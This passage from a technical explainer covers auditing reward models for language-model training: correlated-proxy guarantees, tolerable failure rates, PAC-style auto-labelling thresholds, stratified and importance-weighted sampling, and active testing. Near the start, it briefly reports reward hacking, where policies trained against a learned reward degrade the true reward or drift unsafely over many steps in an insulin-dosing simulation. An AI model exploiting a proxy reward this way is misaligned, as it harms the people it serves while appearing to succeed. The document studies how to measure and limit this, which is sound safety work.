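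Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. It uses the correlation r between the learned and true rewards on the starting policy's behaviour, and the chi-squared divergence χ², another measure of how far the policy has moved. If the learned reward has risen by more than √((1 − r²)χ²) times its standard deviation, the true reward must have improved too. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is 0.44 standard deviations when χ² is 1 and 4.4 when χ² is 100, so the guarantee is most useful when the policy has moved only a little.

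They also trained a language model against a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The two penalised scores are the best from several penalty weights, and a team without access to the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way. Chi-squared penalises making rare responses likelier more heavily than KL does. If a response becomes 1,200 times likelier, as the dangerous one does at τ = 0.5, chi-squared uses the full ratio, while KL uses only its logarithm, about 7.1.

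For systems that act over many steps, a penalty on each action may not be enough. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could stay close to the original at each step and still leave patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

### From failures in use to a tolerated rate

The expected number of failures is the number of responses multiplied by the failure rate, so a team can calculate the highest failure rate it can accept from the number of failures it would accept. If the policy will write 1,000,000 responses before the next audit and the team accepts at most 100 expected safety failures, the failure rate in use must be no more than 0.01%.

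To turn this into a limit on critical errors, the team needs a conversion factor a, the failure rate in use divided by the critical error rate among the audited pairs. The highest tolerable critical error rate is then q_max = 0.01%/a. If a is 1, the running example's true rate of 0.005% leads to 50 failures, which is acceptable. If training makes the failures ten times as common, a is 10 and the same rate leads to 500 failures, which is too many. Filters or other safeguards would lower a. The pool contains no information about what training will do, so the team has to estimate a from policy outputs.

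For the worst failures, even one may be too many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each of n responses fails independently with probability p. Keeping that chance below 5% over a million responses requires a failure rate of about one in 20 million. A single critical error among the 900,000 confident pairs would exceed that rate. With a = 1, the region would have to contain no critical errors, so the team would need safeguards beyond the audit. The paper also finds that a few prompts often account for much of the risk, which is a reason to search for bad groups as well as measure averages.

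The confidence level, 1 − α, determines how often a bad region can pass. At 95%, a region whose critical error rate is above q_max passes at most one time in 20. Over six independent audits of such regions, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 26%. At 99%, that chance would be at most 6%, but a clean sample would need to be about 50% larger.

### The specification for the running example

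The team counts a confident error when careful human review confirms that the reward model prefers the wrong response. Ties don't count. The team assumes for now that a = 1 and checks this assumption using "cross-policy pairs", which match a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy to the same prompt. It keeps only the pairs the reward model is confident about.

| Goal | Pairs covered | Requirement |
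|---|---|---|
| Average error, with every weight set to 1 | The 900,000 confident pairs in the pool | An estimate within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, enough to distinguish 900 errors from 9,000 |
| Critical errors | The same 900,000 pairs | An upper limit of 0.01%, or 90 pairs, at 95% confidence |
| Groups the model gets wrong | Confident pool pairs and cross-policy pairs | A search for groups of at least 50 pairs with half or more wrong, reported as examples and not as a rate |
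| Effect of training | Cross-policy pairs, with a record of whether each response is safe | Separate critical error and unsafe response rates, never averaged with the pool's |

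## Setting the line above which labels go unchecked

A team has to decide how confident a prediction must be before the system accepts it without a human label. The simplest rule treats the model's probabilities as accurate. To keep errors below 10%, for example, the team accepts every prediction with a probability of at least 90%. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied this rule to four language models acting as judges on three sets of human preference pairs. In 11 of the 12 combinations, more than 10% of the accepted judgments were wrong, and in the worst case 25% were. It is safer to have people label a random sample and choose the threshold from the model's errors on that sample.

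### Probably approximately correct labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to label a fixed dataset partly by machine. The team chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, and a risk α of exceeding it. For n preference pairs, the procedure goes like this:

1. Record the model's predicted winner for every pair and an uncertainty score, such as one minus the probability the model gives that winner.
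2. Draw m pairs at random from the whole dataset, with replacement, and have people label them. (The team can also label some kinds of pair more often than others and correct for this with importance weights.)
3. For each uncertainty level u, count the sampled pairs that have an uncertainty of u or less and a wrong prediction. Divided by m, this count estimates L(u), the wrong labels the team would accept up to that level as a share of all n pairs. Calculate an upper bound that is at least as large as L(u) with probability 1 − α.
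4. Start at the lowest uncertainty and move up until the bound first exceeds ε. This level is the threshold.
5. Accept the model's prediction for every pair below the threshold, and have people label every pair at or above it.

Suppose the team in the running example sets ε at 1% and α at 5% and labels 1,000 random pairs from its pool. An exact binomial bound stays below 1% with four or fewer wrong predictions, so the threshold is the uncertainty of the fifth wrong pair. The sample will contain about one wrong pair from the confident region, so the threshold almost certainly falls inside the boundary region and the team accepts all 900,000 confident pairs. If errors occur evenly throughout the boundary region, people still have to label about 88,000 pairs, which would take almost nine rounds. Until then, the team can keep those pairs out of its training data.

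### Why one bound is enough

The procedure tests thousands of possible thresholds, each with a 5% risk of a wrong bound. A team doesn't need stricter bounds to compensate, even though such risks normally add up, because accepting more machine labels never removes a mistake, so L(u) can't fall as u rises.

Let u* be the lowest level at which L(u) exceeds ε. Any threshold at or below u* is safe. The procedure can set a higher threshold only if it moves past u*, which requires the bound at u* to be at most ε. Since L(u*) is above ε, that bound would be wrong, and the chance of this is at most α. Errors in the bounds at other levels don't affect this guarantee.

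This argument works because the denominator is always n. The error rate among the accepted labels can fall as the threshold rises, since a run of correct predictions adds to the denominator without adding errors. Badshah and colleagues try to control this second rate by taking the highest threshold that passes a test on labelled pairs. With a target of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations, a clear improvement on trusting the probabilities. But the guarantee they state does not hold in general. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time at every confidence level, 12% of the accepted judgments will be wrong, so the team should accept none to meet the 10% target. Yet some threshold passes their test whenever the ten most confident judgments in the labelled set are all correct, which happens 28% of the time.

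A second threshold also complicates the argument. In Zeng, Huang and colleagues' (2026) *HyPAC*, a fast model labels the items with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, this cut the cost of labelling by 78.5% compared with using people alone, with an error below 5%. Zeng and colleagues argue that monotonicity again makes a correction unnecessary, but with two thresholds there is no single u*. Many combinations of thresholds can have an error just above the tolerance, and a wrong bound at any of them could let a bad combination through. A team can avoid this by fixing a sequence of combinations in advance, each accepting more machine labels than the last, and stopping at the first one that fails.

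The type of bound also matters when errors are rare. Both papers offer a normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the sample average. If the sample contains no errors, both terms are zero, so the "upper bound" is zero. Candès and colleagues used a betting-based bound, which is valid at any sample size, for their main experiments on categories.

### How many labels it saves

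Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using an image classifier that gets 21.7% of the labels wrong. With ε and α both at 5%, they avoided collecting 59.6% of the human labels on average. In 95% of 1,000 runs, the error in the finished dataset was 4.73% or less.

On this dataset, a fixed cut-off would have done slightly better than the tested threshold. Accepting every label with an uncertainty below 0.1 saved 60.3% of the human labels with an error of 3.2%, and needed no labels for testing. But the same cut-off gave an error of 10.1% when GPT-4o judged whether headlines treated global warming as a serious concern. On that task, the tested threshold kept the error to 4.6% but saved only 28% of the labels. A team can't know which case it is in until it has labelled a random sample.

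The result also holds only for the pool and model the team tested. Refitting the reward model changes its predictions and uncertainties, so the team has to test the threshold again.

### Labelling in rounds

Commercial labelling tools such as Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth were already using thresholds before this work. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analysed a typical system, which trains a new model in each round:

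1. People label a small batch of data, and the system trains a model on all the batches so far.
2. The system finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the model's error on a separate, randomly drawn validation set, plus a safety margin, is within the tolerance.
3. The model labels every point above the threshold, and the system removes those points from the pool. It removes the validation points above the threshold as well, so that the validation set still resembles the remaining pool.
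4. Active learning selects the next batch from what remains.

Removing the points already labelled lets a simple model label data accurately in stages. Vishwakarma and colleagues give an example with two classes of points arranged in concentric circles, where the best single straight line is wrong on half the points. One line trained by active learning labelled about 25% of the data when only its confident predictions were kept. The system that worked in rounds labelled nearly all of the data with an error below 1%, because each new line only had to be right about some of the remaining points.

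Removing points also makes mistakes permanent, because later models don't rescore those points and people don't label any more data from that part of the pool. A reward model that rescores its whole pool after each refit can correct an old error by chance.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε² validation labels per round are enough to keep the excess error near ε. Ignoring constants, that is 100 labels for a tolerance of 10%, 10,000 for 1% and 1,000,000 for 0.1%. In the running example, validating at 1% would use the entire budget for a round, and validating at 0.1% would require labeling every pair in the pool. The bound gets worse if a round accepts only a small share of the remaining points.

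When errors are rare, 1/ε² overestimates the number of labels needed. Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove a matching lower limit on the number of labels, which is proportional to the variance of the errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the variance is about 0.001, so for a tolerance of 0.1% the requirement falls from the order of a million labels to the order of a thousand. For the running example's limit of 0.01% on critical errors, the same reasoning gives on the order of 10,000 labels, which is still a full round.

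Dividing the data into many categories also requires more validation labels. In an experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories of images, the system set a separate threshold for each category, with an error tolerance of 10%. With 2,000 validation labels, or about ten per category, it could not label any images. With 10,000, it labelled 32% of the images with an error of 9.0%. Without the safety margin, it labelled 44%, but the error rose to 13.4%.

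### Better confidence scores

Few labels pass the threshold if the model is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. To separate the two, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, trained a small network called Colander to take the labelling model's last two layers as input and produce new confidence scores that let as many labels as possible pass with few errors. They used half of the validation labels to train Colander and the other half to set the threshold, because scores look better than they really are on the labels used to tune them.

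In one round on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the labelling model was right only 55% of the time. Using the model's own probabilities and an error tolerance of 5%, the system accepted 2.9% of the labels, and 10% of those were wrong. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, raised acceptance to 4.9% and the error rate among accepted labels to 14%. With Colander, the system accepted 50% of the labels, and 3.4% of those were wrong.

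This improvement has a drawback for an audit, because a system that accepts half of its labels instead of 3% leaves far more of them unchecked. Colander also learned from just 500 labels in this test, so it could correct only the kinds of overconfidence that appeared in those 500.

### The error rate among accepted labels

A team that trains only on the accepted machine labels needs to know how many of them are wrong. The tolerance in probably approximately correct labelling does not limit this directly, because it applies to the error rate across all labels, including the human ones, which the procedure assumes are correct. In one comparison on ImageNet with a tolerance of 5%, 12.9% of the machine labels were wrong.

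That comparison comes from *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), whose own method limits the expected error rate among accepted labels. People first label a random calibration set of n items, and the model gets n₀ of them wrong. Each new item then gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of those n₀ mistakes about which the model was more certain than it is about the new label. A low p-value means the model is surer of the new label than it was of nearly all its known mistakes.

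The method sorts the m new items by p-value and finds the last position j at which

m × (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) × p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ α × j,

where p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest p-value and α is now the target error rate. The left side estimates how many wrong labels have a p-value this low, and the right side is the number the team would tolerate among j accepted labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a model that was wrong 21.4% of the time had 72.4% of its answers accepted with a target of 10%. On average, 10.0% of the accepted answers were wrong.

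The average is taken over many repetitions, but a team usually labels a dataset once. With 1,000 calibration labels on MMLU, the error rate exceeded 10% in 48% of runs, although it was below 11.5% in nine runs out of ten. With 100 calibration labels, one run in ten had an error rate of nearly 14% or more. A guarantee like that of Candès and colleagues, which holds with a stated probability, is better for a team that needs a limit it can rely on in a single run.

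When the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the method has nothing to compare new items with, so their p-values are random numbers unrelated to the model's confidence. With a target of 1%, 100 calibration labels without a mistake are enough for the method to accept everything. But a model that is wrong 3% of the time would also get 100 labels right about one time in 20. In the running example, most calibration samples of a few hundred confident pairs would contain no errors.

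### What an average tolerance allows

In the running example, a tolerance of 1% allows 10,000 wrong labels in the pool. The confident region contains only 900, so it would meet the tolerance whether the model was right or wrong on all 45 critical pairs. Even a tolerance of 0.1% would allow 1,000 wrong labels.

The team can repeat the procedure, counting only critical errors. L(u) still never falls as u rises, so the argument for using one bound still applies. With a tolerance of 0.01%, however, 1,000 labels are far too few. Even if none of them reveals a critical error, the upper bound is 0.3% at every level, so the team can't accept any labels unchecked under this procedure.

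A larger sample would not solve the whole problem, because the threshold separates pairs only by uncertainty. Suppose the 45 critical pairs are among the 100,000 the model is most certain about. To have people label all 45, the team would have to set the threshold so low that people also labeled at least 900,000 other pairs.

### Separate thresholds for known groups

If the team knows which kinds of pair could be dangerous, it can test each kind separately. Huang and colleagues looked at three MMLU subjects and found that the error rate among accepted answers was within the target overall but exceeded it in machine learning. Running the method separately on each subject brought all three within the target.

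The groups have to be narrow enough. Take the earlier case in which all 45 critical errors come from 60 pairs about one drug whose safe dose is lower for children. Suppose the confident region has 20,000 pairs on medical questions, 300 of which concern children's doses, and ignore all other errors:

| Group tested | Confident pairs | Share wrong | Within a 1% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole confident region | 900,000 | 0.005% | Yes |
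| Medical questions | 20,000 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Children's doses | 300 | 15% | No |
| This drug for children | 60 | 75% | No |

A separate threshold for medical questions would change nothing. One for questions about children's doses would send many of the 300 pairs to people, and with so few pairs, the team might as well have people label them all.

Larger groups each need their own sample. The team needs about 300 labels to show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 1%, even if every label is clean, so 33 groups would use up a round's budget. Monotonicity removes the need for a correction within a group but not between groups, because each group adds another chance that a bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all 33 results together, the team would need about 650 clean labels per group, or more than 21,000 in total.

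*Multicalibration*, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, adjusts the uncertainty scores instead of the thresholds. The team lists groups, which may overlap, and divides the uncertainty scale into bands. For each group and band, the algorithm compares the average uncertainty with the actual error rate on a labelled sample. If they differ by more than a set amount, it shifts the uncertainty of every item in that group and band by the difference. A shift for one group can make the scores less accurate for an overlapping group, so the algorithm repeats this until no group needs a correction. If the model averaged 0.1% uncertainty on children's doses but was wrong on 15% of the labelled ones, the algorithm would add 14.9 percentage points to their uncertainty. A single threshold for the whole pool could then send them to people.

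Candès and colleagues used multicalibration to save human labels. They had GPT-4o judge the political bias of news articles, sorted the articles into five groups by the leaning of their source, and used three bands. The share of labels saved rose from 13.7% to 16.7%. Their guarantee still covered only the average over the whole dataset, not each group.

The corrections also depend on the sample used to make them. A random sample of 10,000 pairs from the running example's pool would contain about three of the 300 on children's doses. If the model were right on all three, which has a 61% chance, the algorithm would not raise the group's uncertainty. The team would have to sample that group more heavily.

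### Groups nobody has named

Separate thresholds and multicalibration both start from a list of groups. If nobody lists children's doses, only the random sample can reveal errors in the 60 pairs about this drug. A sample of 10,000 from the pool misses all 60 of them 55% of the time. When that happens, the sampled labels are the same whether the model is wrong on 45 of those pairs or none, so any rule that relies only on the sample would treat both cases the same way.

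Software can form groups without anyone naming them, for example by clustering prompts with similar wording. This helps only if the errors make up a large part of some cluster and the team labels enough pairs from it. The 45 errors would be just as hard to find in a cluster of 20,000 medical questions as in a named group of the same size.

The team also cannot require a low error rate in every possible group. The 900 confident errors form a group with an error rate of 100%, so a limit that applied to all groups would allow no errors. The team could only verify that by labelling every pair.

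## Dividing the audit labels

A simple random sample of the pool would put nine tenths of the audit labels in the confident region, where nearly every prediction is right. In the 1930s, survey statisticians worked out how to divide a fixed number of observations between groups such as the confident and boundary regions. Their rule is a good starting point, although it minimises the uncertainty of an overall average, which is only one of the audit's goals.

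### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the team sorts the pairs into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose stratum h holds Nₕ of the pool's N pairs, and the team labels nₕ of them. The estimated error rate of the pool is the sum over strata of

(Nₕ/N) × (share of the nₕ labelled pairs that the model gets wrong).

Apart from a small correction for drawing without replacement, its variance is the sum of

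(Nₕ/N)² × Sₕ²/nₕ,

where Sₕ is the standard deviation of the errors in the stratum. If a share pₕ of the pairs is wrong, Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, for a fixed total, this variance is smallest when each nₕ is proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ. In the running example, that product is 900,000 × 0.0316, or about 28,400, for the confident region and 100,000 × 0.477, or about 47,700, for the boundary region. The confident region therefore gets 37% of the labels. The table compares ways of spending a full round's 10,000 labels on estimating the pool's error rate of 3.59%:

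| Method | Confident labels | Boundary labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | about 9,000 | about 1,000 | 0.186 |
| Strata, in proportion to size | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.154 |
| Strata, equal numbers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.079 |
| Strata, Neyman's rule | 3,736 | 6,264 | 0.076 |

A plain random sample would need about 60,000 labels, six times as many, to match Neyman's rule. The boundary labels also have to be random draws, because active learning picks the hardest pairs in that region and its labels would overstate the error rate.

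The 3,736 confident labels would contain about four errors. With these labels, the team could estimate the confident region's error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, as its specification requires, although the usual formula for that margin is imprecise with so few errors.

The best split depends on the error rate the audit is meant to measure. If 1% of the confident pairs were wrong instead of 0.1%, the confident region's share of the labels would rise from 37% to 65%. A team that planned for the wrong one of these rates would get about a third more variance than with the best split. An equal split would keep the variance within 10% of the minimum at either rate, so it is a sensible choice for a first audit.

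### Estimating the split from a pilot

A team could also label a small pilot sample, estimate each Sₕ and apply Neyman's rule to the rest of its labels. This can fail badly when errors are rare. A pilot of 200 confident pairs has an 82% chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule gives the confident region no further labels.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured how much damage this does. They divided the test set of an online-comment classifier into five equal groups by confidence. The classifier's error rates ran from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. One method used a small pilot to set the whole split. Another gave each new label to the group where it was expected to reduce variance most, based on the current estimates. With 2,000 labels, the methods' mean squared errors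 were 16 and 34 times that of the ideal split, which was based on the true standard deviations. The second method put 1,506 labels in the least confident group, where the ideal number was 703. With only 100 labels, both methods' errors were less than twice that of the ideal split, and these ratios rose with the number of labels.

Their own method randomly draws a plausible standard deviation for each group, from a range that is wide when the group has few labels. It then gives the next label to the group where that draw implies the largest gain, so a group with no observed errors keeps receiving some labels. The method's mean squared error stayed within about 8% of the ideal, while an equal split's was up to 21% worse. However, the lowest error rate in any of their groups was 2%, twenty times the rate in the running example's confident region.

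Predicted standard deviations can also mislead. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) estimated them from image classifiers' own predictions. Neyman's rule did much better than the baseline on some tasks and worse on others, where dividing labels in proportion to group size was safer.

Labels can also differ in price. Morikawa and colleagues give the adjusted rule, in which nₕ is proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ divided by the square root of the cost of one label. If medical pairs need an expert who charges four times the usual price, the medical stratum gets half as many labels, relative to the other strata, as it would at the usual price.

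### Severity and topic

With severity weights, Sₕ becomes the standard deviation of the weighted errors. If all errors in the boundary region have a weight of 1, giving the 45 critical errors in the confident region a weight of 10 raises that region's share of the labels from 37% to 59%, and a weight of 100 raises it to 93%. Yet 9,300 random labels in the confident region would include only about 0.5 critical errors on average, so most audits would find none.

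Stratifying by topic as well as by margin can help much more. Suppose the confident region's 20,000 medical pairs contain all 45 critical errors and 15 ordinary ones. The team makes these pairs a stratum of their own and keeps the weight of 100:

| Stratum | Pairs | Labels out of 10,000 | Critical errors expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, medical | 20,000 | about 5,590 | 12.6 |
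| Confident, other topics | 880,000 | about 1,600 | 0 |
| Boundary | 100,000 | about 2,810 | 0 |

The separate stratum cuts the number of labels needed for a given precision by a factor of about 16. Without the severity weights, the stratum would receive only about 140 labels, and separating it would hardly improve the estimate, because the extra errors barely affect an unweighted average.

The benefit depends on choosing the right topic. If the critical errors concerned household chemicals instead, they would be among the 880,000 other pairs, and 1,600 labels would have only an 8% chance of including one. Morikawa and colleagues warn that a split designed to estimate one average can leave too few labels for groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of labels per stratum. Ten topics with three margin bands each make 30 strata, so a minimum of 50 labels per stratum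 would use 1,500.

The team needs to define its strata before it sees the labels. The best strata contain pairs with similar chances of being wrong. In the image experiments, strata based on a stronger model's predictions gave more precise estimates than strata based on a weaker model's, and strata based on visual similarity gave the least precise estimates.

### Unequal chances for single pairs

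Instead of giving every pair in a stratum the same chance, the team can set a separate chance for each pair. Let p(x) be the probability of picking pair x in a plain random draw, which is 1/N, and let q(x) be the probability the team uses instead. The estimate from n draws is the average of w(x) × ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the loss, meaning the error multiplied by any severity weight, and

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

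is the importance weight. If a pair has ten times its normal chance, its result counts for a tenth. If it has a tenth of its normal chance, its result counts ten times.

The weights keep the estimate unbiased. Its expected value is the sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × ℓ(x) over all pairs. The q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of p(x)ℓ(x), which is the true average loss L. This works for any q that gives every wrong pair some chance of selection.

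The choice of q does affect the variance. Let m(x) be the expected squared loss for pair x, given what the team knows before labelling it. The variance is

(1/n) × [sum of p(x)²m(x)/q(x) − L²],

and only the sum depends on q. Because the probabilities q(x) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the sum is at least the square of the total of p(x)√m(x). It reaches this minimum when

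q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √m(x).

The best sampling density is therefore the population density times the square root of the expected squared loss. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives a rule of the same form for estimates that combine human labels with a model's predictions.

When every error has a weight of 1, m(x) is the probability that the model is wrong. A boundary pair with a 35% chance of error is 350 times as likely to be wrong as a confident pair with a 0.1% chance, but its chance of selection should be only about 19 times as high (the square root of 350). The confident region then gets 32% of the draws, close to its share under Neyman's rule.

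If the team made the chance of selection proportional to the probability of error rather than to its square root, only 2.5% of draws would come from the confident region. The sum in the variance formula would then equal L, as it does for a plain random sample, so the team would gain nothing from the extra effort.

### Active testing

Active testing uses a model to choose which test items people label. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach used in most later work. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the human label and, from that, where the tested model is likely to be wrong.

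A team normally draws without replacement, so that it never pays for the same pair twice, and the simple weights above no longer fit exactly. Kossen and colleagues use the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had developed for training. For M labels from a pool of N pairs, LURE is the average of vₘ × ℓₘ, where ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th pair and

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

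Here qₘ is the chance that the m-th draw would pick the pair it did. If all N − m + 1 pairs remaining before that draw have the same chance, the term in square brackets is zero and the weight is 1. If the drawn pair had half that chance, the weight is close to 2 when M is small compared with N. If the team labels the whole pool, M = N, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact. The chances can change after every label, so the team can update the surrogate as it goes.

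The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model it helps to test. If the reward model serves as its own surrogate, their predictions can never differ, and the team must rely entirely on the reward model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues advise against this unless computing power is scarce and the uncertainty is trustworthy. They found that an ensemble of similar models was a robust choice, and that a random forest, a quite different kind of model, could help evaluate a neural network. On image datasets, their method estimated the loss much more precisely than random sampling with the same number of labels.

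Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) later pointed out in *Active Surrogate Estimators* that LURE's first draws use a surrogate that has learned little, and that the poorly chosen weights from those draws remain in the estimate. Their alternative averages the surrogate's predicted loss over every item in the pool. This avoids the weights, but any mistake the surrogate makes directly affects the estimate, so the method is poorly suited to an audit meant to catch a model's confident mistakes.

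In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. They put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never retrained it. Across four text classification tasks and up to 400 labels, the method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. The method did poorly when the larger model tested itself on one sentiment dataset, which Berrada and colleagues traced to the dataset's many incorrect labels. When the model is right about a pair and the human label is wrong, the pair looks like a confident error by the model, and its low chance of selection gives it a large weight.

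Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce the effect of the weights with a further model, which predicts a label for every item in the pool. Let gᵢ be the loss that item i would have if this predicted label were correct, and let G be the average of gᵢ over the pool. They replace each measured loss ℓᵢ with

ℓᵢ − b(gᵢ − G),

and apply LURE to the result. The subtracted terms average zero over the pool, so the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed b. If the predictions track the true losses, the remaining values vary less and large weights do less damage. The chances of selection are proportional to the root mean square of these remaining values, as the surrogate predicts them.

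They tested this method on four tables of numerical data and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions each. It was generally more accurate than random sampling, LURE and the 2022 method, though one setting of it only matched random sampling on one image dataset. Its confidence intervals were also narrower. Ordinary LURE did worse than random sampling on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. None of these experiments involved preference pairs or errors as rare as those in the confident region.

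### When the sampling score is overconfident

Suppose the team audits only the confident region and uses the reward model's own probabilities to set each pair's chance of selection. For 800,000 of the pairs, the model gives an accurate error probability of 0.05%, so 400 of them are wrong. The model is most certain about the other 100,000. Their margins of about 16 imply an error probability of one in 10 million, but 500 of them, or 0.5%, are wrong.

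The team follows the square-root rule and makes 10,000 draws. Each of the 100,000 pairs in this group is about 1/71 as likely to be drawn as a pair outside it, so only about 18 draws come from the group. There is a 92% chance that none of them reveals an error.

In those audits, the team typically finds five errors among the other pairs. Each represents about 80 errors in the region, so the team reports a total of about 400, with a standard error of about 180. With a plain random sample of the same size, the team would find ten errors on average and report about 900, with a standard error of about 285. The targeted audit looks more precise, but it misses more than half of the errors.

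In the other 8% of audits, at least one draw is an error from the neglected group. That error represents about 5,700 others, so the estimated total jumps to about 6,000. The estimate is still unbiased, averaging 900 over all audits, but hardly any individual audit gives a number near that. If all 45 critical errors are in this group, the targeted audit has less than a 1% chance of finding one, compared with 39% for the random sample.

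A surrogate that shares the reward model's blind spot would cause the same failure. Li and colleagues show a milder version of this failure with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. They trained a model on a small dataset, which made its uncertainty estimates poor, and used those estimates to decide which people to survey. The results were less accurate and much more variable than those from surveying people at random.

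Something similar can happen when a team samples from a policy instead of a fixed pool. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) made failures more common by reversing the changes that safety training had made to a model's output probabilities and pushing the probabilities further in the same direction. They then weighted each failure by its probability under the model being tested divided by its probability under the altered model. The weighted estimates were accurate for one-line pieces of code that can fail in only one way. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, the estimates were sometimes far off, and the altered model did not always produce every kind of failure. Their alternative method extrapolates from how the failure rate changes as the alteration gets weaker.

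### Mixing in plain random draws

The remedy is to make a share λ of the draws plain random ones. The chance of picking pair x becomes

q(x) = (1 − λ) × s(x) + λ × p(x),

where s(x) is the chance based on the score. Since q(x) is never less than λp(x), no importance weight can exceed 1/λ. With a random share of 20%, no result counts for more than five times its normal amount. This guarantees every pair a sampling floor, a minimum chance of selection that it keeps however sure the model is. The table applies it to the previous example:

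| Random share λ | Weight of the 100,000 most certain pairs | Draws from them | Chance of missing all 500 of their errors | True standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 18 | 92% | 1,690 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 127 | 53% | 650 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 236 | 31% | 490 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 564 | 6% | 350 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,111 | 0.4% | 285 |

In this example the score is worse than useless, so a purely random sample is best. The team usually won't know that in advance, but the mixture limits the harm whether the score is good or bad. If the score is perfect, mixing raises the sum in the variance formula by a factor of at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.25 when λ is 20%. If the score is terrible, the sum is at most 1/λ times its value under purely random sampling, so at the same λ the audit is at worst roughly as good as a random sample one fifth of its size.

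Li and colleagues estimate how large the model's errors are for different kinds of item, then choose the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. A more cautious version allows for mistakes in those estimates by minimising the worst variance within a set range. In the approval survey, this beat both plain random sampling and sampling by uncertainty. Their guarantee that the mixture is at least as good as either method holds for large samples and requires accurate error estimates. A reward model's past labels contain very few confident errors, so a λ calculated from them could easily be too small. The team would be safer fixing λ beforehand, based on the largest weight it can tolerate.

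### One label for training and audit

Standard active learning selects confident pairs with probability zero, and importance weighting can't correct for that because it would require dividing by zero. If the team instead selects pairs randomly with known probabilities, it can use the same label both to train the reward model and to audit it.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, worked this out for training. Their method goes through the data one point at a time:

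1. Calculate a probability π of labelling the point, from the point itself and all the labels so far.
2. Label it with that probability.
3. If a person labels it, add it to the training data with a weight of 1/π.
4. Fit the model that has the lowest weighted loss.

The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss for every candidate model, not only the current one. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if π never falls below a fixed floor, the method eventually finds the best model in its class, even if none is perfect.

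On Dasgupta's line, the learner that always queried the point nearest its threshold missed group 2, which held 5% of the points. Of every 1,000 points, 50 would be in group 2, and with a floor of 10%, about 5 of those would be labeled. Each would have a weight of 10, so together they would count as 50 points. The weighted data would show that the learner's threshold is wrong on 5% of points and the better one on 2.5%.

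With a floor of π_min, the worst-case bound on the number of labels is 2/π_min² times the bound for ordinary learning, or 200 times for a floor of 10%. Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this with a version that sets π according to how much the remaining plausible models disagree about a point. This version never needs many more labels than ordinary learning, but the team must keep track of all those models, which is impractical for large neural networks.

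Experiments with simpler rules suggest that random selection lowers accuracy only slightly when active learning is working and improves it a lot when it isn't. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (Jethava, 2019) compared several rules on 22 datasets. The starting set of 100 labels was unrepresentative of the data because it was split equally between the common and rare classes. One rule labelled points at random in proportion to their uncertainty, after adjusting the model's probabilities so that no point's uncertainty was zero. On a dataset of forest types, it reached 69.4% accuracy, against 55.4% for always choosing the most uncertain points and 69.5% for choosing completely at random. Making 5% of the choices random raised the accuracy of the most-uncertain rule only to 59.8%. On most datasets, the rules were within a percentage point of each other.

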